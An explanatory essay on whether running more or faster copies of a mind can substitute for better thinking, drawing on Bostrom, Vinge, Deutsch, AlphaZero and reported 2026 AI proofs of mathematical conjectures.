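Extra parameters help a model partly because they store more, and a larger brain might help for the same reason. Sotala's argument leaves out this possibility. Brain studies can't easily test it because researchers can't add storage to a brain while keeping the amount of computation the same, as they can with a mixture of experts.

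## The objection that quantity of thought is not quality

A common objection to arguments like Sotala's is that more thinking of the same kind may never produce better thinking. Developers who only add processors to an existing model get more copies of it or faster answers from it. A wider network can think better in a single pass, but developers have to train it as a new model.

### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's three forms

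In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which speed alone wouldn't produce. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Wilks (2019) similarly points out that calculators have done arithmetic very fast for decades, and nobody considers them intelligent.

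Running the dog's mind faster gives it more serial depth, so its trains of thought can be arbitrarily long. If it still never reaches a human insight, it must lack something that neither breadth nor depth provides.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three forms that a mind far beyond ours could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, summarises them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but faster.
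- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds. It does best on tasks that split into parts, and it improves when it gets more members or organises them better.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, even if it is no faster than they are.

Running a thousand copies of a language model is a step towards the collective form, and running one copy on faster chips is a step towards the speed form. The objection is that neither leads to quality.

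Bostrom uses comparisons to argue that quality of thought is separate from quantity. Humans can do things that other animals can't, and some otherwise capable people lack one particular ability, such as recognising a simple tune. Bostrom also points out that small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers are far more capable than apes without belonging to a large civilisation, which suggests that they have better brains. But *Superintelligence 5* points out that even an isolated band inherits knowledge from many earlier generations through language. It therefore belongs to a collective much larger than the band itself.

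Pollock's notes on *Superintelligence* reproduce Bostrom's description of problems that a loosely connected collective might be unable to solve. The parts of these problems depend on each other in complicated ways, and nobody can check the steps of a solution separately. The problems might also require "new representational frameworks" that are too deep or complicated for people. Bostrom thinks some scientific breakthroughs, strategic decisions and works of art may be like this, and speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human brain isn't suited to it.

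When the parts of a problem depend on each other, the main difficulty is dividing the work. One mind could work through the parts in order if it had enough time, and Bostrom allows that a speed superintelligence might solve some of these problems. Lacking the right framework is a more serious obstacle, because extra time doesn't help a mind that can't represent the problem properly.

### What the objection assumes

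The strongest version of the objection has four premises:

1. Some problems are impossible to solve without a particular concept.
2. Some minds can't form that concept, however long they think.
3. A copy of a mind can form only the concepts that the original can.
4. Copies that exchange messages can't form a concept that none of them could form alone.

If all four are true, no number of copies will solve such a problem. The chance of success on one attempt is zero, so by the coverage formula it is also zero for a million attempts.

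An old puzzle shows how much a concept can matter. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the other 62. People can try for hours without finding out. But a domino always covers one black and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the remaining 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

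A computer without the concept of colour can still reach the same answer by trying every arrangement, though this takes far more computation. The search is feasible on a chessboard, but the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the board's area, while the colour argument is just as short for a board with a thousand squares on each side.

The claim that a language model can't form a concept at all is also hard to defend. A model gives every token some probability, so unless its developer cuts off the unlikely ones, any text can appear, including text that introduces a new concept. But the probability may be extremely small. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 tokens and the model typically gives the right next token a 50% chance. It will write the proof about once in 10^301 attempts. If the typical chance is 99%, it will succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Any proof can be worded in many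 ways, which makes success more likely in both cases, but the gap between them remains enormous.

The premise about messages is doubtful too. Billions of neurons together have the concept of a prime number, though no single neuron does. However, neurons aren't a crowd of similar thinkers, because evolution and learning have organised them into specialised parts. In the passage that AI Impacts has online, Bostrom explains that seeing feels easier than geometry, despite the computation it takes, because the brain has parts dedicated to vision. A mind with similar parts for engineering or programming would have a big advantage over ours. Extra processors could therefore improve a mind's quality if training organised them into such a part, but running more copies of the old mind doesn't do that.

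### A person with pencil and paper

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could differ from ours in quality. He holds that people can in principle understand anything that anyone could explain, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program given enough time and memory. On his view, other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory, both of which technology can increase.

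Readers of *Superintelligence 5* discussed a similar idea from one of Bostrom's notes. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computation, including those of a superintelligent program, so an apparent difference in quality might just be a difference in speed.

Some readers doubted that people are accurate enough, and one compared the task to double-entry bookkeeping, which is slow and full of errors. But repetition can correct random errors. The largest Gemma 3 model does about 54 billion multiplications and additions for each token. If a clerk gets 5% of them wrong at random, doing each one 31 times and keeping the most common result reduces the chance of any error in the whole token to about 1%. Time is a bigger problem. At ten seconds per operation, the clerk would need more than 500,000 years to produce one token, including the repetitions.

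A clerk who follows written rules wouldn't be the one doing the thinking, even if the clerk were immortal. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule-book. Searle concluded that the person doesn't understand the conversation. Some critics replied that the person and the book together might understand it, but they didn't claim that the person alone does.

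In the Gemma example, the quality of the answers depends on the rules, not on the clerk who follows them. A genius in the clerk's place would produce the same answers, but replacing the model's weights with those of a worse model would make the answers worse.

One reader made the related point that a monkey with an extremely fast computer would still have no idea how to use it to get bananas. Universality therefore lets a mind run a better program once it has one, but doesn't guarantee that it can find one. Deutsch thinks people can find one, because he believes they can create explanations without limit as well as follow them. If he is right, no concept is permanently beyond people, but that wouldn't help Vinge's dog. A given AI model could resemble either.

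### What it costs to search

If each attempt has some chance of success and a verifier can recognise a right answer, repeated attempts will eventually find one. Suppose a good model solves a problem once in 10 attempts on average and a poor one once in 10^12. The poor model then needs 10^11 times as many attempts. At five cents an attempt, about what one answer from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost in Yang and colleagues' tests, the average solution costs 50 cents with the good model and $50 billion with the poor one. Even if the poor model were a thousand times cheaper to run, its average solution would cost $50 million. In principle, more attempts can make up for lower quality here, but hardly anyone could afford them.

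The verifier also has to be extremely reliable. If it accepts one wrong answer in a million, it will accept about a million wrong answers before the poor mind produces a right one. A proof checker can be far more reliable than that, but nobody has a comparable test for a business strategy or a philosophical theory.

Search takes far fewer attempts if the mind can check each step separately. Suppose the poor mind's chance of 1 in 10^12 comes from four steps, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. It needs only about 4,000 attempts at single steps if it can check each one before going on, but about a trillion attempts at the whole problem if it finds out only at the end whether all four were right. Large numbers therefore help least with problems whose steps nobody can verify separately, and Bostrom was right to single those out.

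Adding more minds also helps more when the minds differ. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with a million times our population. If a scientist like Newton or Einstein is born once for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at the same time. A million copies of one ordinary physicist would include none. AI agents that run on the same model are more like the copies, because they tend to repeat the same few answers.

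One reader of *Superintelligence 5* doubted that even MegaEarth would benefit much. The reader estimated that there may be 1,000 to 10,000 times as many composers today as in the 18th and 19th centuries, but saw no sign of 1,000 Mozarts. By the reader's count, significant advances per scientist also fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed the way science is organised, arguing that it keeps most discoveries from getting attention.

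Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each new experiment had to be much more complicated than the last. Either reason could explain the decline even if MegaEarth had as many geniuses as Bostrom supposes, so the decline is weak evidence against his example.

### Turning search into skill

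Bostrom grants that a collective might solve the hardest problems if it first made itself more intelligent. AI developers have a well-tested way to make a system more intelligent. They let it search widely and then train it on what it finds. Even if copies of a model can form only the concepts the original can, a successor trained on their rare successes may be able to form new ones.

The chess program AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, learned this way. Its neural network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The network starts with random weights, and training repeats three steps:

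1. AlphaZero plays against itself. Before each move it explores 800 continuations, guided by the network, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the result of the game.
3. The improved network guides the next searches, which find still better moves.

After nine hours of training and 44 million games, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so AlphaZero's better judgement more than made up for examining a thousandth as many positions.

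However, AlphaZero ran a large network on every position, and its specialized chips did far more arithmetic per second than Stockfish's processors. Its better evaluation of positions therefore relied on a great deal of parallel computation within each pass through the network, as well as on training.

Search was still valuable after training. In 2017, Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, a similar program for the board game Go. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, the program scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice. The network alone was almost as strong as the program that had used search to beat the European champion two years earlier. But with a gap of more than 2,000 points, the version with search would win almost every game against the network alone. In 2020, Stockfish's developers combined the two approaches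 by adding a small neural network trained on the results of searches.

Training AlphaZero required serial as well as parallel computation. Thousands of chips played separate games at the same time, but the network went through 700,000 updates, each of which built on the one before.

Chess suits this method unusually well because every game has a result, so even two very weak players produce something to learn from. A thousand failed attempts at an open mathematical problem may produce nothing useful. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs a million attempts to collect 1,000 successes for training, and one that succeeds once in 10^12 needs 10^15.

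Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems. Mirtaheri and colleagues' model, for example, improved greatly after training on its own successful routes. But this requires intermediate problems that the model can already sometimes solve, and there may be none on the way to a really new concept.

### Persistence and insight in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used 64 subagents to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture in just under an hour. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, holds that if removing a single connection never splits off part of a network of points and connections, the network has a set of loops that together use each connection exactly twice. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because every edge borders two faces. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* recounts that a similar method works for any network that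 can be drawn on paper without lines crossing. Other networks don't have faces that work this way.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof short and elementary and thought people could have found it in the 1980s. Bloom traces its main ideas to a 1983 paper. He suspects that a mathematician would have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and given up, while the AI kept trying small variations. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests another reason why people missed it. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

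OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* told the model to assume that a proof existed and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. To keep the agents from all having the same idea, it told the lead agent to keep most of the others from knowing which approach looked best, and to move some to neglected approaches when too many converged on one. Other agents checked every candidate proof for errors.

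The number of agents alone is unlikely to explain this success, because 64 agents working for an hour do less than three days' work for one, and mathematicians had spent far longer on the problem over fifty years. If each agent had a 1 in 10^12 chance of success, the 64 together would have had almost no chance, but if each had a 1% chance, they would have had a 47% chance together. So unless OpenAI had made a huge number of earlier runs, each agent must already have had a realistic chance of solving the problem, and using 64 may mainly have saved time. This fits Noam Brown's view that the Navier–Stokes run succeeded mainly because the model was very powerful.

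Persistence is a much less convincing explanation for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. This 87-year-old conjecture is about polynomial maps, which in this case turn three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two points that are close enough together never land on the same spot. According to the conjecture, no two points do, however far apart.

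In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same point. Anyone can check this with a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also verified it with a proof assistant in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

Finding such a map is much harder than checking it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, while a polynomial of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Even the map's three polynomials together have only 360. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would find one. If each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 maps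 to try, too many for a blind search even with a fast and perfect verifier.

Mathematicians have since worked out where the example comes from, and Tao's version of the explanation shows how much the right idea can shrink a search. He starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) comes from three different pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. These pairs are far apart, and with a suitable condition on the two factors, pairs that are close together always have different products. Multiplication already behaves like the map that the conjecture rules out, but on the wrong kind of space. Ordinary three-dimensional space comes from taking a slice of it, and there are only three essentially different kinds of slice to try, one of which works.

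Tao's explanation came after the discovery, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. People also contributed. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports Bartosz Naskręcki's caution that it took more than a one-line prompt. The search almost certainly began with a good idea of where to look.

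In another case, a deeper search produced a result after many quick attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attack the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which went much deeper, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. They found a new lower bound, but not a proof. Depth probably helped, but the checks may have helped too, as may the fact that the result was more modest than a proof.

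None of these results clearly required a new mathematical concept. The same is true of an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The tools already existed, but apparently nobody had applied them to this kind of problem.

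Bloom expects AI to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory, patience and belief, but thinks these are probably a small share of open problems. Published successes can't show how small that share is. OpenAI reported that it had solved ten problems on which the main result hadn't advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each, but Willison (2026) notes that it didn't say how many others it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten solutions would be a 50% success rate from 20 attempts, but only 1% from 1,000. Even a full list of failures wouldn't show which problems needed a new concept and which needed only more spending.
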